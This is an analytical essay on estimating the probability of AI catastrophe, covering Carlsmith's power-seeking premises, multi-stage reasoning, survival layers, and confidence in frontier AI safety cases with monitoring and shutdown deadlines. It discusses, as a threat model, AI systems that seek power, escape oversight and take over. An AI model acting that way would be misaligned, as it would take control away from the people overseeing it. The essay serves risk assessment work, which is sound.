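The cyber-misuse models start from attacks that have already happened, so incident data can anchor some of their inputs. Nobody has such data on a permanent loss of human control over AI. People either guess the probability of that event directly or split it into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates. Critics say multiplying tends to give far too low an answer.

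### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) assesses an argument that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The argument is about what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as research, military strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. He estimates the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier premises are true.

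| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 30% | 50% |
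| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The last premise starts at 95 percent, so the table raises it by only five points, to 100 percent. The two premises at 40 percent matter most. On a logarithmic scale, they account for half of the fall from 5.1 to 1.6 percent, because a ten-point cut removes a quarter of 40 percent but only about a tenth of 95 percent.

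An error of ten percentage points is modest for questions like these. When Carlsmith entered his own low-end and high-end estimates, the overall probability ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. He reports that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In a May 2022 note, he raised it to more than 10 percent without specifying which premises had changed. Adding eight points to each of the first five premises and five to the last would have been enough to produce that increase.

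He also suspects that his estimates are subject to biases in both directions. The people he talks to most about AI risk are friends and colleagues who already worry about it, which may push his numbers up. On the other hand, his argument describes "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He tried to allow for both, but only roughly.

### The charge of a multiple-stage fallacy

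The standard criticism of multi-stage arguments comes from Yudkowsky's post *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which discusses a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver published in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance, and arrived at 2 percent overall. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. On Silver's figures, he had a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

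Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks the main mistake in such forecasts is failing to update on the earlier stages. Silver probably pictured the later contests as they looked to him in August, when he should have pictured them in a world where Trump had already been winning for months. For example, suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, who passes each stage with probability 0.8, or a weak one, who passes each with probability 0.2. Judged separately, each stage is one he has a 0.5 chance of passing. But a candidate who has passed four stages is almost certainly a strong one, so his chance of passing the last two is 0.64 rather than 0.25. His chance of passing all six is 0.13, more than eight times the 0.016 that comes from multiplying six probabilities of 0.5.

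Yudkowsky adds that people who know this rule still find it hard to follow, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one. To judge Carlsmith's fifth premise, for example, an assessor has to imagine that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite every warning and safeguard, and then ask what else is probably true of a world where that could happen.

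Another part of the charge is that people avoid extreme probabilities, which fits the pull toward 0.50 found in experiments. If every stage gets a middling probability, adding stages always lowers the overall probability, and a motivated skeptic will be tempted to add more. Trump's last two stages needed probabilities of about 90 and 80 percent to match the markets in March 2016. Yudkowsky thinks those figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them. In Carlsmith's argument, an assessor who thinks catastrophe is 90 percent likely has to give the six premises an average of 98 percent. An assessor who won't go above 90 percent for any premise can't reach an overall probability above 53 percent.

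The remaining part concerns steps that the outcome doesn't need. Yudkowsky says this played no critical role in Silver's forecast, but it does apply to Carlsmith's second and third premises. Carlsmith himself notes that somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or might deploy a dangerous one by accident, even though deploying it never looked attractive. He calls his total a lower bound and would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases, which is 20 to 40 percent of the total.

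The election is weak evidence for any of this. The Alignment Forum wiki page *multiple stage fallacy* grants that Silver might have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance, and faults him only for giving each of the last two stages 50 percent. Both judgments can be correct, because if the last two stages together deserved 72 percent, Silver could have kept his total by giving each of the first four about 38 percent. Traders in the March markets also knew much more than that Trump had passed four stages, such as which of his rivals were still in the race.

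### In defense of multiplying

The multiplication itself is not the mistake. For any events $A_1$ to $A_n$,

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

This is the chain rule, which is exact whether or not the events depend on each other. If the total is wrong, either some factor is wrong or the outcome can happen without one of the steps. Anyone who objects to a particular multi-stage argument should therefore be able to identify the wrong factor or the unnecessary step.

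In his post, Yudkowsky also called a calculation by the blogger Jeff Kaufman "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman had estimated the chance that cronics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. He replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, as he had explained in a footnote. He said he knew of no alternative route worth including, since he gave physical revival less than a 0.1 percent chance. He also denied being a motivated skeptic, because he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand on a probability at which he would sign up.

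He conceded that it is hard to imagine having already watched several unlikely steps succeed, and he takes forecasts of this kind less seriously for that reason. He also conceded that the first version of his model had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75 percent chance of failure, which he later corrected. This is a good example of how middling estimates can compound unintentionally.

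Kaufman defends the method in general by noting that businesses routinely predict how many potential customers will buy by estimating the share who get through each step. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled in a comment quoted under Yudkowsky's post that the best forecasters there used it all the time. Both cases are encouraging, but sales departments can count how many people drop out at each step and tournament forecasters soon learn whether they were right, and neither check is possible for the end of human control. Kaufman says it would take many more examples than Yudkowsky's two to settle whether the method helps.

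Carlsmith anticipated the charge in his report and listed all three parts of it. He replied that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. Some outcomes require many things to happen, and someone who estimates the probability of such an outcome as a whole can easily overlook how many. Bar-Hillel's subjects made this mistake when they overestimated their chances of drawing seven red marbles in a row.

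He also recast the argument as three premises: APS systems become possible (65 percent), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35 percent), and deployed systems then cause an existential catastrophe (20 percent). The product is 4.6 percent. He wrote positive versions too, with premises that things will go well, and got a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

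This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, as Carlsmith partly acknowledges, because he had grown used to thinking in six premises and was trying to make the versions consistent. The probabilities in the six-premise positive version are just 100 percent minus the originals. The shorter version's total is also slightly too low. It drops the premise about incentives, and removing a requirement can't make the catastrophe less likely, so the total should be at least 5.1 percent. Rounding to the nearest five points is enough to explain the gap, but it also means the comparison can't detect a bias of a few points.

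Using fewer premises does little to protect against a shared bias of a fixed number of percentage points. Shifting all three probabilities by ten points in either direction gives a range from 1.4 to 10.1 percent, which is proportionally almost as wide as the range for six premises. This is because a premise that combines more claims gets a lower probability, and ten points is a larger share of a low probability.

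An argument that lists routes to catastrophe, instead of requirements for it, can mislead in the opposite direction by making the risk look too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this problem. Assigning a moderate-sounding 10 percent to each of eight independent routes gives a 57 percent chance of catastrophe. The same calculation is a multi-stage argument for survival, since humanity has to avoid all eight routes, and $0.9^8$ is 0.43. Reluctance to use extreme numbers can therefore make AI look too safe if the assessor describes catastrophe as requiring several conditions, or too dangerous if the assessor describes survival that way.

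### Ten steps to 0.4 percent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, provide the hardest test of the charge against multi-stage arguments, because they multiplied ten probabilities and knew the objections to doing so. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 percent. The contest defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The paper calls this "transformative AGI" to distinguish it from systems that are merely very capable.

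| Step, given the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
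| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |
| **Product** | **0.4%** |

The geometric mean of these ten probabilities is 58 percent, so ten steps at 58 percent each would give the same overall probability. An overall probability of 10 percent requires a geometric mean of 79 percent. That is not an extreme number, and three of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own estimates are at or above 90 percent, though they say that getting above 10 percent overall seems to require probabilities that "feel unreasonably high". They would have to change their view of the harder steps to get there.

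The lowest estimate, 16 percent, comes from a calculation rather than a general reluctance to commit. The paper takes the human brain as the best guide to how much computing an AGI needs, but gives an 80 percent chance that the real requirement is between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more. It estimates that hardware in 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. An AGI that needs as much computing as a brain would therefore still cost far too much, so the 16 percent comes mostly from the chance that it needs much less.

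They also conditioned their estimates carefully, and doing so didn't always raise them. In a world on its way to transformative AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today. But they also expect a higher risk of heavy regulation and of war, because a country may attack a rival that is about to gain the technology. Yudkowsky's examples are all of people who should have raised their later probabilities, whereas here success at the early steps gives some people a reason to stop the later ones.

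If all ten estimates are ten percentage points too low, correcting them raises the total from 0.4 to 2.3 percent, with the last three steps, already at 90 percent or more, reaching 100. The new total is nearly six times as high but still well below 10 percent. A modest shared bias could therefore make the 0.4 percent figure badly wrong, yet correcting it would not bring the total into the judges' range.

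The steps themselves are easier to question. AI may not need to learn faster than humans, since a system that learns slowly could be trained once and copied many times. Robots are necessary only because the contest's definition includes physical work, so a reader who worries about AI that can do all intellectual work does not need that step. Removing those two steps raises the total to 1.7 percent.

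Events up to late 2026 bear most directly on the first two steps. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Given these results, the 60 percent estimate for the algorithms looks low. They are weaker evidence about whether AI can quickly learn skills that take humans years of practice. The agents' running costs are evidence on the third step, but only for work they can already do. The rules in the EU and California bear on the regulation step, but they require developers to assess and manage risks, not to stop development. All of this provides little evidence about robots or how fast chip production can grow.

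If the first two steps were certain and nothing else changed, the total would be 1.7 percent. To reach 10 percent, the average probability of the other eight steps would have to rise from 60 percent to 75. The real disagreement is over whether those estimates should rise. An assessor who treats the early successes as evidence only about algorithms will leave the other eight unchanged, while one who thinks they show that AI progress in general is faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected, and that AI will soon speed up work on chips and robots, will raise several at once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were pessimistic about AI speeding up hardware progress, because energy efficiency is already close to limits set by semiconductor physics.

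### Distributions instead of single numbers

A single probability for each step also hides how much people disagree about it. Froolow (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, replaced the single numbers with a spread of survey answers and concluded that the risk was much lower than most people in the field believed. The essay was an entry in a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 15 percent if somebody builds AGI.

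Froolow, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk. They estimated conditional probabilities for six steps similar to Carlsmith's, but the survey assumed that AGI exists, set no deadline, and added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately give an AI a catastrophic task. Froolow then made 5,000 synthetic forecasts by multiplying six answers, one for each question, each drawn separately at random from the respondents. Slightly more than half of the forecasts were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent of them were 50 percent or higher.

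The essay's headline figure of 1.6 percent is the *geometric mean of the odds* of these forecasts. To calculate it, Froolow converted each probability to odds, averaged the logarithms of the odds, and converted the result back to a probability. Taking the arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 forecasts instead gives about 9.7 percent, roughly six times as much.

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each is independently either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chance. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 percent in a quarter of cases, 9 percent in half and 81 percent in the remaining quarter, so it is below 10 percent three times out of four, as Froolow's argument predicts. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 12.5 percent. But the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 25 percent, the same result an assessor gets by ignoring the spread and multiplying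 0.5 by 0.5.

This always happens when the factors are independent, because the mean of their product then equals the product of their means, however widely each factor varies. Froolow's data confirm this. In the discussion that followed the essay, Froolow multiplied the arithmetic means of the answers to the six questions and got 9.74 percent, almost the same as the mean of the 5,000 simulated forecasts. Froolow is right that one very low factor makes a product small and that no high factor can offset it, since no probability exceeds 1. But the few products in which every factor is high are large enough to offset the many small ones when the mean is taken.

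Which average is right depends on what the forecasts represent. The essay treats them as worlds we might be living in. The probability of a catastrophe is then the arithmetic mean of the forecasts. It is calculated by multiplying the risk in each world by the chance that we are in it and adding up the results. The 5 percent of worlds with a risk of at least 50 percent contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, so the total can't be 1.6 percent.

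The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify for pooling several forecasters' opinions on the same event. Froolow thinks either average is defensible here and cares more about the distribution than about any summary of it. The distribution is useful for some decisions, such as what to research. If the risk is probably tiny but could be enormous, finding out which is worth a lot of money. Froolow recommends more research on questions that would distinguish these cases, especially whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. The value of that research doesn't make 1.6 percent the right probability to bet on.

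The essay contrasts the 1.6 percent with 18.7 percent, which it describes as the estimate without uncertainty. The gap between them comes from two changes in averaging. Froolow got 18.7 percent by averaging the answers to each question with the geometric mean of odds and then multiplying the averages. The geometric mean of odds gives great weight to answers near 0 or 100 percent. If one person says 50 percent and another says 99.9, it gives 97 percent, while the arithmetic mean is 75. Using arithmetic means for the questions lowers the total from 18.7 to 9.7 percent, and using the geometric mean of odds for the finished products then lowers it to 1.6.

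### What happens when people's answers are mixed

The synthetic forecasts also combine answers from different respondents. Suppose one respondent gives all six steps a probability of 0.2 and another gives them all 0.9. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives 0.00006 and 0.53, with a mean of 0.27. If a simulation instead picks one of the two at random for each step, the mean is $0.55^6 = 0.028$, about a tenth as large.

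The chain rule applies only within one set of beliefs, which is another reason for caution. A pessimist's estimate for the fifth step assumes that the first four have happened in the world as the pessimist understands it. Multiplying that estimate by an optimist's estimate for the fourth step doesn't give a probability that follows from either person's beliefs. SaferAI's cyber models avoid this problem by drawing all the inputs in a run from the same expert.

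Mixing seems to have nearly halved the mean in Froolow's survey. When Froolow multiplied each person's own six answers, the arithmetic mean of the products was about 17.3 percent, compared with 9.6 or 9.7 percent for the mixed forecasts, though the figures are not perfectly comparable because some respondents had skipped questions. Froolow had warned in the essay that the method was "incredibly brittle" when parameters are correlated, and later judged that an error of this size did not undermine an argument about orders of magnitude.

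Keeping each person's answers together doesn't make them accurate. A respondent might give high answers throughout because of a coherent theory of how AI will develop, in which case the correlation between the answers is information about the world. The respondent might also have a gloomy temperament, which biases all the answers in the same direction. The arithmetic mean of 17.3 percent includes the effects of both.

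The survey also allows a rough test of the multiple-stage charge, because respondents estimated the probability of the whole catastrophe directly as well as stage by stage. The direct answers averaged 23.2 percent, using the geometric mean of odds. When Froolow multiplied each person's stage estimates and averaged the products the same way, the result was 2.3 percent, a tenth of the direct figure. Froolow concluded that people's answers were fairly consistent by comparing the 23.2 percent with the 18.7 percent, but the 18.7 percent is a product of averages across people, which can hide inconsistency within each person's answers.

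That gap is in the direction Yudkowsky predicts. A few respondents with very low answers may account for much of it, since this kind of average is sensitive to them. When Froolow removed outlying answers from the mixed forecasts, their average rose from 1.6 to about 7 percent. Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show which answer is biased, because people who judge a chain of events in one go tend to overestimate its probability.

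### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival and ask what could prevent AI from destroying humanity. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, sets out their model and criticizes it. The model has four layers of protection:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make it so.
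- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable systems that do have destructive goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so with $T$, $C$, $A$ and $O$ for the success of each layer, the probability of doom is

$$P(D) = P(\text{not } T)\,P(\text{not } C \mid \text{not } T)\,P(\text{not } A \mid \text{not } T, C)\,P(\text{not } O \mid \text{not } T, C, A)$$

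where "not $T, C, A$" means that none of those layers holds. If each layer has an even chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the total is $0.5^4 = 6.25$ percent. A shared error of ten points would make it 2.6 or 13 percent. The structure is the same as Carlsmith's, but an assessor who thinks about layers is looking for ways to be safe, while one who thinks about premises is looking for ways to be in danger. An unlisted layer makes the total too high, whereas an unlisted route to catastrophe makes Carlsmith's too low.

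Grossi accepts the formula but doubts that oversight should start with an even chance of success. People will probably use AI to oversee powerful AI, and this works only if the overseeing AI is itself aligned. Suppose half of the chance of successful oversight depends on aligned AI. Once alignment has failed, oversight succeeds with probability 0.25 instead of 0.5. The total rises to 9.4 percent, a 50 percent increase, though Grossi's paper gives the increase as roughly 33 percent. If a third of the chance depends on alignment and another third on a research ban, the total is 10.4 percent.

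The dependence between alignment and oversight is real, and an assessor who ignores it will understate the risk. Grossi's new numbers are less persuasive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had already defined the probability for oversight as conditional on the failure of the earlier layers, so anyone who gave it 0.5 on that definition has no reason to lower it again. Grossi's numbers also rest on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing favors one over another. He acknowledges that this principle is controversial.

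Recording only whether each layer succeeded or failed can hide how layers affect one another. In one of Grossi's scenarios, a frightening accident leads governments to restrict AI research, and funding dries up. Powerful AI arrives anyway, mainly by improving itself, and the people who have to oversee it are working with outdated methods. "The ban failed" describes both this case and one where nobody tried to impose a ban, but oversight may be much less likely to work after a ban has been tried. If a failed ban lowers the chance of successful oversight from 50 to 30 percent, the total rises from 6.25 to 8.75 percent. An assessor can include this effect by splitting the ban layer in two, though this adds another number to estimate.

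Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also suggest a further layer for survival stories that nobody has thought of. Grossi objects that no one can know what probability to give it. Giving it an even chance of failure halves the total to 3.1 percent. If the layer contains four separate stories, each with an even chance of failing, the total falls to 0.4 percent. Counting the result of Grossi's refinement of oversight, the same rule of indifference gives totals from 0.4 to 10.4 percent, a 27-fold range that depends only on how the assessor divides up the possibilities.

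## Confidence in safety cases

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's four layers are reasons to think that humanity will survive. In a safety case, a developer gives similar reasons to think that a single AI system is safe, and those reasons may be mistaken. A reader therefore has to judge both how much risk the system poses if the argument is right and how likely the argument is to be right.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a weather forecast to explain the difference between a risk estimate and confidence in that estimate. If a forecaster says tomorrow will be sunny, and such forecasts are wrong one time in 20, a listener can be 95 percent confident in this one. The 95 percent measures how reliable the forecasting is. A safety case might claim that a system has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of enabling a billion-dollar cyberattack,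 and a reviewer might have 90 percent confidence in that claim. The other 10 percent is the probability that the true chance is higher than 1 in 1,000, perhaps much higher.

Developers can often gain confidence by claiming less. A claim that allows for a stated chance of harm is easier to support than "This system poses no cyber risk."

### Claims, side-claims and defeaters

Barrett and colleagues tested Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Barrett's team applied it to a published template for a "cyber inability" case, which argues that an AI system lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks.

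A *claim* in a safety case is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the developer can take the system offline within a day". *Evidence*, such as a successful test of the emergency shutdown, supports a claim directly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an *argument* as the rule that connects a claim with its evidence or with smaller claims. A *side-claim* states what has to be true for that connection to hold, which in this example is that the test resembled a real emergency.

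A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of the case. Records of a real emergency in which the shutdown took three days would count directly against the claim. Gaps in the test log would cast doubt on the evidence. If the staff knew about the test in advance, the evidence could be accurate and still fail to support the claim, because people may act differently under pressure.

In Assurance 2.0, an open defeater leaves the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. The developer has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or show that the risk is small and accept the defeater as a residual doubt. Barrett and colleagues found that the last option can be circular for AI. In their example, monitoring is meant to catch kinds of attack that nobody could foresee. If reviewers doubt the monitoring, the developer can accept that doubt only after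 assessing the risk from attacks the monitoring misses, and nobody can do that well for attacks nobody has imagined.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes an older way to measure progress, which is to count how many of the known defeaters the developer has resolved. The cyber template lists eight, so resolving five would give a score of "5|8". The score doesn't distinguish a trivial defeater from a fatal one, and it can't include defeaters nobody has thought of.

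Developers have a motive to overlook defeaters, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that challengers inside and outside the company look for them. The researchers expect the two sides' biases to cancel, as a prosecutor's and a defense lawyer's are supposed to. But biases cancel only if they are about equally strong, and challengers who rely on the same flawed benchmark as the developer will make the same errors.

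High confidence in a claim may also owe little to the evidence. One measure of how much a piece of evidence $E$ supports a claim $C$ is

$$\log \frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(C)}$$

A test that raises a developer's confidence in a claim from 94 to 95 percent provides almost no evidence for it, far less than a test that raises confidence from 50 to 95 percent. If most of the confidence in every claim comes from prior optimism about the model, the estimates share a bias, no matter how many tests the safety case cites.

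### The product rule and the sum of doubts

Suppose a parent claim is true if a side-claim $W$ and the subclaims $S_1$ to $S_n$ are all true. Assurance 2.0 originally offered two ways to calculate confidence in the parent claim. The *product rule* assumes that the claims are independent and multiplies:

$$P(\text{parent}) = P(W) \times P(S_1) \times \cdots \times P(S_n)$$

The *sum of doubts* starts from the doubt about each claim, which is 1 minus the confidence in it. The argument fails only if at least one of the claims is false, and the probability of that can never be higher than the sum of the separate doubts. This gives a lower bound:

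$$P(\text{parent}) \geq 1 - (d_W + d_1 + \cdots + d_n)$$

If the doubts add up to more than 1, the bound is zero. With two claims at 0.90 each, the product rule gives 0.81, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gives 0.80. The difference of 0.01 is the probability that both claims are false, which the sum counts twice.

The product rule assumes that the claims are independent, but the sum of doubts holds however the claims depend on one another. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, list the sum of doubts as needing no assumption about dependence. Barrett and colleagues incorrectly write that both rules assume independence. Their derivation also treats the sum as exact when the claims are independent, but it is exact when no two claims can be false together.

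The product rule assumes that claims are independent, and this assumption matters more when confidence is low. For two claims at 0.60, the rule gives 0.36, but the probability that both are true could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60. The lower bound is 1 minus the sum of the two doubts, 0.40 and 0.40. An assessor who doesn't know how the claims are related can rely on 0.20 as a minimum, provided the 0.60 figures are right. The bound doesn't protect against biased inputs, because if every doubt is half as large as it should be, their sum is also half as large as it should be.

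### A seven-day deadline

One branch of the cyber template concerns new kinds of attack. Barrett and colleagues added invented details to show how the calculation works. In their example, no new kind of attack has ever caused more than a billion dollars of damage within seven days of its detection, so the developer undertakes to detect any such attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this deadline:

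| Subclaim | Confidence from evidence | Side-claim | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff update the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The system goes offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The last column comes from Bloomfield and Rushby's later discussion of the example. Dividing it by the first column of numbers gives the values for the side-claims.

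Without the side-claims, the product rule would give a confidence of 0.43 and the sum-of-doubts rule would give 0.30. With them, the product rule gives about 0.2, and the sum-of-doubts rule gives 0 because the doubts add up to 1.3. There is also a seventh component, the side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay.

Barrett and colleagues then calculated how confident the developer must be in each of the seven components to be 95 percent confident in the deadline. If confidence is the same for all seven, each needs about 99.3 percent under either rule, since $0.993^7$ is about 0.95 and seven doubts of 0.7 percent add up to about 5 percent. They expect that level to be extremely difficult to reach for any of these claims. It also leaves very little room for bias. If the right confidence in each component is 98.3 percent, one percentage point lower, confidence in the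 deadline should be 89 percent, which more than doubles the doubt. A complete safety case has many more components, and with 50, each would need about 99.9 percent to reach the same 95 percent overall.

The probability of meeting the deadline is higher than 0.2, because the developer could still succeed if one component were false. For example, if detection took two days and the update took four, the system could still be offline on the seventh day. If the developer meets the deadline half the time when at least one component is false, the probability of meeting it is $0.22 + 0.78 \times 0.5 = 0.61$.

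Bloomfield and Rushby think the product rule happens to be exactly right for this example, because each activity follows the one before and the claims are worded to reflect that. But this is the chain rule again, which requires each confidence to assume that the earlier claims are true, and the wording doesn't guarantee that. The second claim is about what happens after staff detect an attack, whereas the chain rule requires the confidence an assessor would have in that claim after learning that monitoring catches *every* new kind of attack within a day. A company that could do that probably has a capable and well-funded security team, so the assessor should be more confident about the update too. Barrett and colleagues point out that the three activities may share a budget and staff.

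Both rules also penalize thoroughness, since a developer who leaves an assumption unstated gets a higher score than one who writes it down. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result by hand to correct for this. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

### When doubt outweighs the claimed risk

The 95 percent target may also be too low for severe harms. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) calculated how much assurance a claim of low failure probability gives when an expert isn't certain of it. Suppose the expert has a doubt of $x$ about the claim that a system fails with probability less than $y$ each time it is needed, and won't say anything more precise.

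The worst case consistent with this is that the failure probability is just below $y$ if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The probability of failure on the next occasion is then at most

$$(1 - x)\,y + x = x + y - xy$$

If an expert is 99 percent confident that the system fails less than 1 time in 1,000, the doubt $x$ is 0.01 and the claimed bound $y$ is 0.001, so the worst-case failure probability is 0.011. That is 11 times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. Strengthening the claim to 1 in 10,000 with the same doubt lowers the worst case only to 0.0101. Cutting the doubt to 0.001 with the original claim lowers it to 0.002. To support an overall figure of 1 in 1,000, the expert could be 99.95 percent confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000.

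Experts may not be able to judge their own confidence that precisely. In the experiments with causes of death, people who gave odds of 100 to 1 on their answers were right only 73 percent of the time. If 99 percent confidence in a safety claim were equally inflated, the worst case would be about 0.27.

It is pessimistic to assume that the system is certain to fail if the claim is false, because testing would normally reveal a system that always fails. If the expert can also rule out any failure probability above 0.1, the worst case falls from 0.011 to about 0.002. But for a catastrophe that can happen only once, the developer has no record of past occasions from which to set such a limit.

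Less extreme assumptions can still make the average risk much worse than the most likely figure. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety system after a presentation, questions and a group discussion. Three doubters gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90 percent confident that its failure probability was below 1 in 100, but the mean failure probability implied by their judgments was about 1 in 100. Safety assessors sometimes allow for this by accepting a weaker claim than the evidence seems to support. For the protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, doubts about how the software was developed led assessors to raise the claimed failure probability tenfold.

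Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), applied similar reasoning to very small risk estimates, such as those for the chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. Their argument splits the risk according to whether the reasoning behind the estimate is sound:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{unsound})\,P(\text{unsound})$$

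Bloomfield and Rushby suggest an equivalent formula for refining the risk estimate in a safety case. Suppose a developer puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, and reviewers have 95 percent confidence in the developer's argument. If the chance would be 1 in 100 without that argument, the overall chance is about 6 in 10,000, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the chance would instead be 1 in 10, the overall chance is about 50 in 10,000.

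A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the second term doesn't have to be large, but someone has to estimate it. The worst-case formula avoids that estimate by setting the probability of harm to 1 when the claim is false. With 95 percent confidence in the claim, the bound can't fall below 5 percent, however safe the developer says the system is.

### Whether a second line of argument helps

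If one argument leaves too much doubt, a developer can add another that reaches the same conclusion in a different way. Engineers call these arguments *legs*. If two independent legs each leave 10 percent doubt, the chance that both are wrong is 1 percent.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) examines a case in which the two legs of an argument are unlikely to be independent. The first leg relies on testing a software system, which requires an *oracle*, a way of telling whether the system's response to each test is correct. The second leg is a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification. If the specification is wrong, the proof may establish the wrong thing, and the oracle is more likely to be wrong too.

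Littlewood and Wright modeled these relations with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of uncertain quantities and the conditional probabilities that connect them. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third. If the first leg left 10 percent doubt, the two legs together would leave about 3 percent rather than 1 percent.

Adding legs to a safety argument helps less when the legs share a weakness, just as backup parts help less when a single cause can make them all fail. If each leg carries 10 percent doubt, and 2 percentage points of that doubt come from an assumption both legs need, the chance that both fail is about 2.7 percent.

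Littlewood and Wright also found that a second leg can lower confidence even when its result is entirely favorable. Suppose that, of 1,000 hypothetical systems, 800 are safe, 180 are unsafe, and another 20 are unsafe but still meet their specifications because the specifications are too loose. All 800 safe systems pass the tests, as do 9 of the 180 and all 20 with loose specifications. A system that passes is therefore safe with probability $800/829$, or 96.5 percent.

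Proofs are hard to complete, so suppose they succeed for only 60 percent of the safe systems, all 20 unsafe systems with loose specifications, and 10 percent of the other 180 unsafe systems. A successful proof by itself raises confidence from 80 to 93 percent. But most of the unsafe systems that pass the tests have loose specifications, so among systems that pass, the unsafe ones are slightly more likely than the safe ones to have a successful proof. If the two results are otherwise unrelated, adding the proof to a successful test lowers confidence from 96.5 to 95.8 percent. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

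Evidence adds most when it would be surprising unless the claim were true. Barrett and colleagues give the factor by which a second piece of evidence, $E_2$, multiplies the confidence that remains after the first, $E_1$:

$$\frac{P(C \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(C \mid E_1)} = \frac{P(E_2 \mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1)}$$

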